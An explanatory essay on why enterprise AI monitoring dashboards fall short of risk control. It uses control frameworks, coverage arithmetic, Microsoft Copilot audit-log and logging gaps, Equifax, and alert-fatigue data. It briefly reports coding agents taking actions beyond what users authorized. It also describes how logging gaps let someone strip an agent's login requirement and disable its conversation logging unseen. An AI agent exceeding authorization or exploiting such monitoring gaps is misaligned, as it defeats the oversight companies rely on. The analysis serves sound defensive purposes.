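# How Enterprises Come to Mistake AI Monitoring Dashboards for Effective Risk Control

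## What AI monitoring products do, and what makes something a control

AI monitoring products record, count and display what a company's AI systems do. They include logging tools, observability tools (which reconstruct how a system behaved from the data it emitted) and AI gateways, which sit between a company's applications and the AI models they call. Most feed a dashboard, a screen that summarizes the data as counts, rates, alerts and status marks. Security teams use these products to look for attacks, and other teams use them to track spending or keep compliance records.

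Auditors and risk managers use the word "control" for a measure that changes how likely or how severe a harm is. A monitoring product may be a control, part of one, or neither, depending on what happens to the data it collects. A company that has bought such a product therefore needs to know when seeing what AI does justifies believing that its risks are controlled.

### One request, from the employee to the company record

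In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a supplier writes to say that it has changed banks. An employee in accounts payable gives the letter to an AI agent (a program built on a language model that uses other software to carry out multi-step tasks) and tells it to update the supplier's record.

The agent can keep a time-stamped log of events that records who started the session and with what instruction. Honeycomb, which sells observability software, notes in its documentation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can emit such data itself, including the names of the models and tools it uses. The company using the agent can also restrict it at this point. It can withhold the agent from staff who do not need it, or set it to ask for confirmation before it changes anything. The employee's request adds one to the session count on the dashboard.

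The agent then sends the AI gateway a prompt made up of the instruction and the text of the letter. Soto's article for the log-analysis company Splunk, *Splunking the LLM Gateways. Search Head Meets Prompt Head*, lists what a gateway can log about each request: the user and application, the model and its provider, the region, the response time, the estimated cost and the number of tokens (the units of text in which providers measure use). It can also log the prompt, the response and each decision to allow or deny. The gateway can refuse users who lack permission, cap requests or spending, and run a content filter. The filter checks text against rules or with a classifier, then blocks it, masks part of it or flags it. If the letter contained hidden instructions to hijack the agent, a filter might catch them. The dashboard receives the totals for requests, tokens, cost and refusals.

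Next, the gateway forwards the prompt to the model, which returns a request to use a tool, in this case the supplier database, with the new account number filled in. The gateway can log that response and check the tool against a list of permitted ones. Suppose the model got one digit of the account number wrong. The tool is still on the list, the filter doesn't flag the number, and the dashboard counts the call as successful.

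The model only requests the change, and the agent carries it out. The agent's call to the database may never pass through the AI gateway, in which case a record of it exists only if the agent or the database keeps one. To connect the records of a task, an investigator needs a trace, which is a set of records, called spans, that share an identifier. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for such data, defines a span for each call to a model that generates a response or requests a tool call. Honeycomb lists other operations that can have spans, such as retrieving documents, executing a tool or invoking an agent. With spans for all these steps, an investigator could follow the wrong digit from the letter to the database. Soto promises this end-to-end view only for "a properly instrumented agentic architecture".

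The database is the last system that can block the change. It can deny the agent permission to edit bank details, or hold the edit until a second employee has compared it with the letter. If it does neither, it stores the wrong number, adds a line to its own change log and returns a success code.

Whether anyone learns that an agent has entered the wrong bank details depends on the alerts, which the software sends when the data meet a rule. A rule that covers every change of bank details by an agent would produce an alert, but rules about error rates, cost or activity at odd hours would not. If those are the only rules, the dashboard shows a completed task with no errors, and the next payment goes to the wrong account.

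### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

Much of the standard vocabulary of control comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint venture of five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. Its general framework, last revised in 2013, has five components and 17 principles. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies them to AI that generates text, images or code. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, adapts the framework for government in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), whose definitions are more exact than COSO's.

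A preventive control stops an unwanted event before it happens. In the supplier case, this is the hold until a second employee has looked at the letter. A detective control finds the event afterwards. For example, a clerk could phone each supplier every afternoon if its bank details changed that day. A corrective control repairs the damage or its cause, by restoring the old number, recalling the payment or fixing the step that garbled the digit. COSO tells companies to design controls of all three types for their significant risks. GAO treats correction as part of detection. Under its definition, a detective control must "discover and timely correct" the event, and its effectiveness depends on how promptly it does so.

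The line in the database's change log is evidence that the number changed, but storing it does not reduce the likelihood or size of the loss. The line becomes part of a detective control when a clerk reads it and phones the supplier, or when a program checks the number and freezes the payment. GAO gives as an example of a control managers' responses to incidents flagged in system log reports, where the report is only an input to the response. COSO likewise recommends logs of prompts, outputs and model versions as material for investigations and audits.

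A log may prevent some harm because people behave better when they know that someone may check it. GAO notes that controls can deter fraud by raising the chance of detection and prosecution. Deterrence doesn't prevent honest mistakes, however, and it works only on people who expect somebody to look and respond, so it also depends on action.

In an example from COSO, an AI agent reconciles accounts and posts a match automatically only when its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a queue for human review. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, logged evidence, and a check of sampled entries afterwards. The threshold and the queue prevent errors, the sampling detects them, and the log lets a reviewer confirm that the approvals took place. Without the threshold, the queue and the sampling, wrong entries could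 reach the books even if the log were complete.

GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, because pursuing a wrong payment costs more than preventing it and may recover nothing. Where prevention is impossible, it calls for stronger and faster detection. An AI gateway that blocks a request is a preventive control against whatever it blocks. Logs and dashboards are usually detective controls at best.

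### Whether a control works, and how much risk is left

Having the right type of control is not enough. GAO also has managers evaluate its design, implementation and operating effectiveness. A control has a design deficiency if it would miss its objective even when it runs as intended. COSO describes a monitoring system that looked for duplicate supplier records but failed to match them once records for new suppliers arrived in a local currency format. The system ran as intended, but its design did not allow for that format. A control is implemented if it exists and is in use.

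Operating effectiveness is whether people or software applied the control consistently over a period of time, when it mattered and as designed. GAO adds that a control fails in operation when the person performing it lacks the necessary authority or competence, as when an analyst receives the alert about the bank details but has no power to freeze a payment. A green mark beside the alert rule on a dashboard can show that the rule has been implemented, in the sense that it is switched on. It doesn't show whether the rule covers the right events or whether anyone dealt with last month's alerts.

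The purpose of all this is to reduce risk, and the framework has two terms for the amount. Inherent risk is the risk a company would face if management did nothing about it. Residual risk is what remains after management has responded. Suppose that the company's agents change 10,000 supplier records a year and get 0.5 percent of them wrong. The inherent risk, counted in records to keep things simple, is 50 bad records. If the second employee stops 80 percent of those, 10 get through. If the afternoon phone calls catch half of the 10 before a payment goes out, the residual risk is 5:

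10,000 × 0.005 × (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.5) = 5

Suppose a monitoring product replaces the second employee and the phone calls, and it logs all 10,000 changes. Its coverage, the share of relevant AI activity that it records, is 100 percent. If nobody acts on the log, the residual risk is 50.

The company can reasonably call the risk controlled when it has evidence for an estimate like the 5, and when 5 is within the limit it has set. The evidence has to show how many errors the review and the phone calls each caught and missed, and whether both continued all year. The monitoring product can supply some of that evidence, but a count of logged changes is not an estimate of the number of bad records.

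The word "monitoring" adds to the confusion. In COSO's internal-control framework, monitoring is one of the five components and means checking the controls, which for AI involves verifying that they remain effective as models, data, prompts and vendors change. Sellers of AI software use the same word for watching the AI. A company that relies on its dashboard to satisfy the framework's monitoring component may therefore have checked none of its controls. COSO advises pairing dashboards with scheduled in-depth reviews, and warns that monitoring systems also need to be checked because their detection rules go out of date.

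### Six things to monitor

Monitoring an AI system covers several activities, which *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts into six categories. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the report in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4.

| Category | What it asks | In the supplier case |
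|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Did the right account number reach the record? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across the infrastructure? | Did the gateway, model and database respond, and how fast? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Can the employee tell what the agent changed, and why? |
| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Was the letter forged, or did it hide instructions to the agent? |
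| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant laws, standards and rules? | Did the company handle the bank data as the law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | How do such agents affect suppliers and clerks in general? |

The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 federal staff, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest, for the NIST AI Consortium, had 157 attendees. A literature review ran alongside them, beginning with 23 papers and ending with 87. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers into the same classes. These methods are a good way to learn what practitioners find difficult, but they cannot measure how often monitoring fails or how much harm it averts. The largest workshop also drew heavily from academia, with about 84 attendees describing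 themselves as academic researchers, though people could choose more than one role.

Some of these categories are much easier for a product to display than others. An AI gateway can get nearly all the data for operational monitoring from its own traffic. It calculates latency from the request and response times, calculates cost by multiplying tokens by price, and counts the calls that returned an error code. The most basic instrumentation logs that a call succeeded in 1.4 seconds, whether the account number in the response was right or wrong.

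To know whether the number is right, someone has to compare it with the letter or, better, check it with the supplier. Rao and colleagues list the shortage of "ground truth" data (verified correct answers) among the barriers to functionality monitoring. One paper in their review describes these answers as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" once a system is in use. Workshop attendees also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are plentiful rather than where the answer is likely to be.

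Splunk's add-on for AI gateways also focuses mostly on events that software can detect without checking whether an answer was correct. According to Soto, its event types include errors, high token use, off-hours activity and retries. The add-on can also show prompts and responses, so security staff can search them for signs of attack. A reviewer could also check the answers, but the company has to provide the reviewer and the correct answers.

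### The case for monitoring

Companies still have good reason to monitor, because they cannot investigate or correct a failure that nobody has observed. Testing before release does not remove this need. Rao and colleagues point out that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings, that a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and that some models have detected when they were being evaluated and so may behave differently in use. Companies can therefore find some faults only by recording what happens when the model is in use.

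Attendees at the workshops agreed on the need but still asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" In a case COSO uses as an illustration, a legal team could. The team relied on AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. Quarterly monitoring flagged that a vendor's update to its text-recognition software had made the results worse, and the team went back to the earlier version within 24 hours. It had the power to undo the update, and it had a reason to do so only because someone was monitoring accuracy rather than uptime.

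Records also limit the damage from a failure that has already happened. When the supplier complains about the missing payment, a company with good traces can find out whether the wrong digit came from the letter, the model or the database. It can also find every other record that the agent changed in the same way, whereas without traces it may have to recheck all 10,000.

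## Missing records and protections that only appear to be on

An investigator can trace a wrong account number through the records only if the records exist. Monitoring products miss some AI activity, and the log doesn't show how much. A log of 5,940 sessions would look the same whether the company ran 5,940 sessions that month or 10,000. To learn how many are missing, someone has to compare the log with a count from another source.

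Numbering each request as it arrives at an AI gateway helps a little, because a jump from 817 to 819 shows that request 818 is missing. It doesn't reveal requests that never reached the gateway, since those were never numbered.

### How 59 percent becomes 99 percent

Suppose that a company's staff and agents run 10,000 AI sessions in a month. Of these, 6,000 pass through the gateway, which logs 5,940 and loses 60 to a storage fault. The gateway can count its own arrivals, so the dashboard divides 5,940 by 6,000 and displays 99 percent. Coverage, measured against all 10,000 sessions, is much lower:

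5,940 / 10,000 = (6,000 / 10,000) × (5,940 / 6,000) = 0.60 × 0.99 = 0.594

The dashboard shows only the 99 percent figure. Repairing the storage fault would raise that figure to 100 percent but would raise coverage only from 59.4 to 60 percent. Routing another 2,000 sessions through the gateway instead would raise coverage to 79.2 percent, and the dashboard would still show 99 percent. A team that judges its progress by the dashboard therefore has a reason to fix the storage and not to change the routing.

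Some people avoid a gateway because of its filters, so the unrecorded sessions may not resemble the recorded ones, which makes the gap matter more. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 sessions exposed confidential data, 10 of them in the log and 40 outside it. The exposure rate in the log is 0.17 percent, but the true rate is 0.5 percent and the rate among unrecorded sessions is about 1 percent. From the log alone, the company can be sure only that there were at least 10 exposures. If it knew that 4,060 sessions were missing, it could put the maximum at 4,070, but without that number it can't set a maximum. An auditor who samples the log has the same problem, because the sample can't include unrecorded sessions.

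### Where the unrecorded sessions come from

The simplest way around a gateway is a personal account. The employee in accounts payable could paste the supplier's letter into a chatbot at home, or on a private account at work, and copy the answer into the database without the gateway recording anything. According to Rao and colleagues, some employees do this even where the employer provides an approved tool, and a workshop attendee complained of not knowing who used which systems, including on personal devices.

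Security companies call this kind of unsanctioned use "shadow AI", and their figures suggest that it is common. According to Verizon's 2026 data breach report, quoted in National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), 67 percent of users accessed AI services through non-corporate accounts on corporate devices. Shadow AI was also the third most common non-malicious insider action that Verizon detected, and its share had quadrupled since the previous year. Akamai, which sells security products, gives another estimate in the title of *Nearly Half of Enterprise AI Use Bypasses Corporate Security* (2026).

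Verizon counted people, some of whom may use a private account once a month and the company's account every day, while Akamai's figure is a share of use. Verizon's figure also leaves out private phones and home computers. Neither figure measures how much the average AI gateway misses, but both make the 40 percent in the example look realistic.

Employees can also use AI without opening a chatbot, for example by clicking a "summarize" button in their email or accounting software. The vendor typically sends the text to a model from its own servers, so the text doesn't pass through the customer's gateway. The customer gets whatever records the vendor keeps and shares. Attendees at the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe found it hard to keep up with vendors' releases and to make sure they could monitor a new feature before anyone used it. Akamai lists browser extensions among the AI tools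 that can expose company data without anyone noticing.

Rao and colleagues list as an open question when an AI feature changes a commercial product so little that nobody needs to monitor it. A spelling suggestion probably needs no monitoring. But each feature that a company declares irrelevant drops out of the total, so the coverage figure rises even though the company keeps no more records than before. The figure therefore means little without a list of the excluded features.

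Developers can bypass the gateway more directly by writing a script that connects to the model's provider with an API key, a credential that lets a program call a model. If the key belongs to the company's account, the provider's invoice includes the use, and someone in finance can compare the tokens billed with the tokens the gateway counted. This check is not possible for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because no provider sends an invoice. Rao and colleagues cite research on how hard it is to track such models after release, when there may be no central body that monitors their use. A company has the same problem on a smaller scale when an engineer runs one on a laptop.

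Finally, a company may have records of a session in several systems but be unable to combine them. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as a barrier to operational monitoring. One paper in their review points out that communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of every agent in a large system at the same instant. Small gaps in each log also compound. If the gateway logs 99 percent of sessions, the agent 95 percent and the database 98 percent, and the losses are independent, only about 92 percent of sessions have a complete trail (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98). Even a complete trail is of limited use unless the three systems share an identifier.

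Records can be scattered even within a single vendor's software. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros) lists three places to look for an exchange with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, which do not all hold the same information: the audit log, compliance records in the user's mailbox, and a separate programming interface. *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) describes entries in Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, that list the user, time, application and files involved but not the prompt. Either the text never reached Purview or the person looking lacks permission to read it. A company may well want to restrict who can read its employees' prompts, but an investigator needs to know whether the text is restricted or missing.

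### Audit records without the file

Microsoft's audit log is supposed to record which documents Microsoft 365 Copilot opens to answer a question. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without the log showing that it had accessed the file. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he reports that a user could cause this deliberately with a simple request, and that it could also happen by accident.

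The log still contained a record of the conversation but, as Office 365 for IT Pros explains, the record did not include the name of the file. A dashboard that counted Copilot interactions would have shown the right number, but a security team that searched for everyone who had opened a certain document would have got an incomplete list with no sign that anything was missing.

Korman noticed the flaw by accident while generating log entries to test a feature that Pistachio was developing. He knew which files he had just opened, so he could see that the log omitted them. He later learned that Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the problem a year earlier. heise online's *AI assistant* dates Bargury's presentation to the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. The logs may therefore have been unreliable for at least a year.

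Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft at once. By July 10 he could see that Copilot's behavior had changed, and on August 2 Microsoft told him that a full fix would follow on August 17. Office 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot after the fix and found the file details in the audit record. Microsoft rated the vulnerability "important", below its top rating of "critical". In a call on August 14, it told Korman that it did not plan to notify customers. It also declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track a vulnerability. It first explained that customers would receive the fix automatically and would not need to do anything. When Korman objected that this was not Microsoft's published policy, the company cited the "important" rating.

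The argument that customers didn't need to do anything is reasonable for entries made after August 17, but it doesn't cover earlier ones. Korman gives the examples of an employee who copies files before leaving to start a competitor and a health-care company that relies on the log to comply with privacy law. A company that had cleared a departing employee because the log showed no access would have had good reason to look again if it had known that records could be missing.

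This account of the exchanges comes from Korman, and heise online's report follows it closely. His tests show that the omission was easy to produce, but not how often it happened. He concludes that any organization using Copilot before August 18 probably has an incomplete log. That is plausible, but an organization can't confirm it from the log alone.

### A gap that closed and then reopened

That same summer, Datadog Security Labs, the research arm of the monitoring software company Datadog, found a similar problem in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. Microsoft's documentation lists the administrative actions that the product logs by default. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes how the researchers created an agent, performed several of those actions, and waited 24 hours for late entries before searching the log. Four of the documented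 event types were missing.

| Change to an agent | August 2025 | October 2025, after the fix | November 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication settings | Not logged | Logged | Missing or inconsistent |
| Settings for logging its conversations | Not logged | Logged | Missing or inconsistent |
| Sharing it with other users | Not logged | Logged | No regression reported |
| Publishing a new version | Not logged | Logged | No regression reported |

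Datadog reported the gaps on September 2. Microsoft reproduced them, rated the issue "important" and restored the logging by October 5, which Datadog confirmed in a retest. The researchers had also reported a fifth event, but Microsoft replied that it was logging as intended and changed the documentation to match.

In another retest in November, two of the four events were missing again. Microsoft said in December that another fix was coming, and by January one of the events sometimes appeared. On March 2, 2026, Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers could not replicate the behavior. Datadog published its findings eight days later and said the problem persisted.

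Both companies may be describing their own tests accurately, because an intermittent fault can appear in one environment and not in another. Datadog does not say how many times it repeated each action, so its report gives no failure rate. The report does show that a successful retest in October did not guarantee success in November. If a customer had checked the log only once, after the fix, the result would have been out of date within weeks.

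The two unreliably logged events are also the ones a security team would most want to see. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, opening it to anonymous users, and switched off the logging of its conversations. In August 2025, neither change would have left an entry in the audit log. Datadog describes this as a possibility and reports no case of it. Its recommended searches for such tampering look for the same two events, so when Copilot Studio fails to log them, the searches return nothing and a security team has no reason to suspect tampering.

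### A confidential label that Copilot ignored

Companies can make a similar mistake about protections. People see on a settings page that an administrator has switched a protection on, and they assume it works.

Microsoft's customers can attach a label such as "Confidential" to an email or a file, but the label may not stop Copilot from using the item unless another rule applies. That rule can be a data loss prevention policy, which stops Copilot from using items with certain labels. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file can be labeled "Highly Confidential" while no rule for Copilot refers to that label. Anyone who opens the file sees the label, but only an administrator who checks the policy would learn that the label has no effect on Copilot.

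In early 2026, the protection failed. Copilot Chat summarized confidential emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders, and TahawulTech reports that it did so even where customers had set up both a confidential label and a data loss prevention policy. Microsoft's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, said that Copilot Chat was "incorrectly" processing emails with a confidential label. Microsoft, which had identified the fault on January 21, blamed a "code issue". HotHardware's *Microsoft Blames Bug For Copilot Exposing Confidential Emails In Summaries* reports that the company began rolling out a fix in early February and contacted some affected users to check that it worked.

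The notice also appeared on a support dashboard for National Health Service (NHS) staff in England. The NHS told BBC News that the contents of any emails Copilot processed had stayed with the people who wrote them, and that no patient information had been exposed.

Microsoft offered a similar defense in a statement printed in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, saying the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorized to see. The emails were the user's own drafts and sent messages. Microsoft said its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", although Copilot had not behaved as intended.

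This is a good answer about the severity of the fault. An employee who reads a summary of an email he wrote learns nothing new, and the incident would have been much more serious if Copilot had shown the email to a colleague. But customers had written the policy to keep confidential text out of Copilot, and it failed to do that. The claim that the policies remained intact can still be true, because a policy can stay unchanged while the software fails to apply it. An administrator who opened the settings page in late January would have seen that the policy was switched on.

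It is hard to say how many companies make this mistake. Harry Mylonas, a governance architect at Amazon's cloud business, claims in The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* that most senior executives believe they have met their duty of care once they apply a label, but this is one specialist's impression. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) describes a survey of security leaders by the software vendor CoreView that suggests more caution. Two-thirds of organizations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear that it would expose confidential data. However, security leaders may be warier than the executives Mylonas had in mind, and a company that worries before it deploys Copilot may still trust the settings page afterwards.

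### The inspection device at Equifax

A case from before the current generation of AI shows the harm that can follow when a protection is inactive. In 2017 attackers stole personal data on about 148 million people from Equifax, an American credit reporting company. Equifax had installed a device to inspect its network traffic for signs of attack. To inspect encrypted traffic, the device needed a valid digital certificate, a file that proves a system's identity and expires on a set date. According to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), after the certificate expired, the device stayed in place and the network continued to work, but encrypted traffic passed through without inspection.

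The attackers got in through a known flaw in the software behind a website where consumers could dispute errors in their credit files. Equifax had scanned its network for the flaw a week after it was announced, but the scan missed it on this site. For about 76 days from May 13, the attackers ran about 9,000 database queries and sent the results out in small amounts over encrypted connections. On July 29 an administrator making routine checks found the expired certificate and replaced it. Once the device was inspecting traffic again, the administrator recognized signs of an intrusion, and Equifax began to block the attackers.

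Official accounts differ on how long the expired certificate had kept the device from inspecting traffic. GAO, whose account rests largely on what Equifax officials told it, says the certificate had expired about 10 months before the breach. The staff report described in the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) says 19 months. SiliconANGLE (2018) reports that Equifax complained of "significant inaccuracies" in the House report. By either account, the certificate had expired well before the theft began.

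How quickly the administrator noticed the intrusion is good evidence that a working device would have revealed it earlier. Earlier detection could have shortened the theft, but it would not have kept the attackers out or fixed the other weaknesses GAO names: unpatched software, databases that Equifax had not isolated from each other, and unencrypted passwords that opened further databases.

This certificate was one of many that Equifax had let expire. The House Oversight Committee found more than 300, 79 of them for monitoring business-critical domains. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in Tech Monitor, worked out that 67 of the company's web applications could not have produced any intrusion alerts for almost two years. Beaumont advised companies to have a process for noticing when alerts stop. A device produces no alerts when the traffic it inspects is clean, but also when it inspects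 nothing. An administrator can tell which is happening by checking the certificate or by planting a harmless event that should set off an alert.

Logs on Equifax's affected systems recorded the attackers' commands throughout the attack, and the attackers did not erase them. Investigators used those logs from August onwards to work out which data the attackers had taken.

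## From a logged event to a prevented harm

Equifax's logs recorded the attackers' commands for about 76 days while the theft continued. Monitoring helps prevent a harm only if six steps succeed. The monitoring product must receive data on the harmful event, record it and flag it. Then someone must open the alert, recognize the problem, and have the authority and time to stop it.

### The detection chain

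The share of harms that a company prevents in this way is the product of six probabilities:

P(prevented) = P(seen) × P(recorded | seen) × P(flagged | recorded) × P(opened | flagged) × P(recognized | opened) × P(stopped | recognized)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(opened | flagged) is the probability that someone opens the alert, given that the product has flagged the event. Each rate covers only the harmful events that have passed every earlier step. Suppose a company's AI agents are about to cause 100 harms. The rates below are hypothetical.

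| Step | Rate | Harms the company can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | 0.80 | 80 |
| Recorded | 0.95 | 76 |
| Flagged | 0.70 | 53 |
| Opened | 0.50 | 27 |
| Recognized | 0.80 | 21 |
| Stopped in time | 0.30 | 6 |

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.30 ≈ 0.064

Five of the six steps succeed at least half the time, yet the company prevents only about 6 harms in 100. If it bought products that monitored and recorded everything, it would prevent about 8. If it instead doubled the last step's success rate to 0.60, perhaps by letting the analyst on duty suspend an agent without asking a manager, it would prevent about 13.

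A company can't plug its average rates into the formula, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose that half the flagged harms occur by day, when staff open 90 percent of the alerts and stop half of the harms they open. At night they open 10 percent and stop a tenth of those. The plain averages are 50 and 30 percent, which multiply to 15 percent, but the company actually stops 23 percent of the flagged harms (45 percent by day and 1 percent at night). Multiplying the averages understates the total and hides that the company has almost no protection at night.

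Real security teams show a similar pattern. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the team that watches for attacks at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. This team, called a security operations center, works around the clock with fewer people at night. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, but staff discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning.

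In November 2021, an attacker got into a server at 3:42 a.m. through a database account that had no password. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded malicious software and began scanning other machines, which set off the first alert. An analyst recognized the intrusion and cut the server off at 7:11, almost three and a half hours after the first alert. By then there had been 1,101 alerts.

AI agents can leave much less time than that. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in the median turn, Claude Code works for about 45 seconds before it stops. An analyst who opens an alert five minutes after it fires will usually find the action complete. The analyst may also not know what to do next. In the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, one practitioner said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

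### Ninety true alerts among 10,089

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful. A detector flags 90 percent of the harmful actions (its sensitivity) and 1 percent of the harmless ones.

True alerts: 100 × 0.90 = 90

False alerts: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Share of alerts that are true: 90 / 10,089 ≈ 0.9 percent

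An employee who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99 percent of the time. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson raised this problem of false alarms in intrusion detection in 2000. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites his estimate that human performance suffers once more than about half of all alarms are false. To reduce the share of false alarms to half in this example, the detector could flag only about 1 in 11,000 harmless actions instead of 1 in 100.

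Measured error rates give a similar result. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, itself a language model, that reviews a coding agent's actions before they run. It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized, but the miss rate is quite uncertain because the sample is small. At these rates, the company in the example would get 83 true alerts and about 4,000 false ones a day, so about 2 percent of its alerts would be true. The classifier's first stage, which Anthropic tuned to miss less, flags 8.5 percent of harmless actions when used alone, which would produce about 85,000 false alerts a day.

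At the supercomputing center, true alerts were rarer still. Its network monitoring produced 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, and Yang and colleagues could tie 1,114 of them, fewer than 1 in 10,000, to successful attacks. About half of all alerts were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matched an event that the center had good reason to allow. After software had blocked what it could, about 13,800 alerts a day still remained for a team of nine.

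The ratio makes the analysts' task look harder than it was, because one attack can set off many alerts. The November intrusion produced 1,101, and an analyst needed to understand only one of them. But some attacks set off none, and four of the 11 successful attacks during the years of alert data were undetectable from the network alerts. These figures come from one research center with an unusually open network, and they leave out alerts from its other tools.

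A company that responds to missed attacks by writing broader rules will get more false alarms. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, found that rules matching a general characteristic, which people believe to increase coverage, significantly increased analysts' workload, as did rules that failed to distinguish successful attacks from unsuccessful ones. The study also showed that better-designed rules could reduce the workload while maintaining coverage.

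### What false alarms do to the people who review them

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alerts, most of them unimportant. Experimental evidence is mixed on whether it makes reviewers miss real attacks, though people often assume it does.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* had participants at an American university play junior security analysts. Each judged 50 simulated alarms about users who seemed to have logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a set in which either 50 or 86 percent of the alarms were false, and analyzed results from 51 participants.

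| Median result | 50 percent false | 86 percent false |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms that participants escalated | 83 percent | 86 percent |
| Escalations that were correct | 80 percent | 33 percent |
| Time to finish | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

More false alarms made participants slower and led them to escalate many harmless events, but the researchers found no significant difference in how many attacks they caught. The mean share caught fell from 78 to 69 percent, but with so few participants, and only seven true alarms in the second set, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also lasted under an hour, which is little time for fatigue to develop. An earlier experiment by Sawyer and Hancock found worse detection of malicious emails only when 99 percent of the messages were harmless, which matches the share of false alerts in the example of the million actions.

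Even reviewers who never lose concentration run out of time. Participants in the 86 percent group took an average of 21 seconds per alarm. At that speed, a first look at 10,089 alerts a day would take about 60 hours, or full shifts for seven to eight people. A company with two reviewers would have to leave most alerts unopened.

Hospital software warns doctors about risky prescriptions and records what they do next, which gives hospitals data from real work. Doctors can dismiss a warning and carry on, which is called an override. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study in which the median override rate for drug-interaction alerts was 87 percent, with a range of 49 to 96 percent across health systems. Nurses in British hospitals who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer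 than 10, according to research summarized in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*. The nursing study relied partly on nurses' self-reports and surveyed them only once, so it can't establish that the alerts caused the difference.

A doctor who overrides a warning may still act on it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of the overrides, the reason they selected was that they would measure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. The data don't show whether they did so, but these are reasonable responses to the alert.

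Alerts can also keep people's attention for years. Clinicians accepted 63 percent of the 2,361 alerts studied in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. These alerts warned about common painkillers only when the patient carried a relevant genetic variant, and the acceptance rate was 60 percent in both 2020 and 2024. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, hospital alert systems have been associated with up to 81 percent fewer medication errors, although override rates can exceed 90 percent. A company should therefore ask how many harmful events its reviewers catch, because it can't work that out from the share of alerts they dismiss.

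### Approving an agent's actions by habit

Some companies ask a person to approve each action before an AI agent takes it. This gives the person time to stop a harmful action, because the agent waits for an answer. Preventing harm still depends on the person recognizing a dangerous action among many harmless ones.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the agent's permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, which suggests that they paid more attention to plans, though people also have more reasons to disagree with a plan. At some point, 62 percent had switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer.

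Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

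The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than engineers at work. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. Still, the gap is large, and the fall during sessions is what one would expect if approval became a habit.

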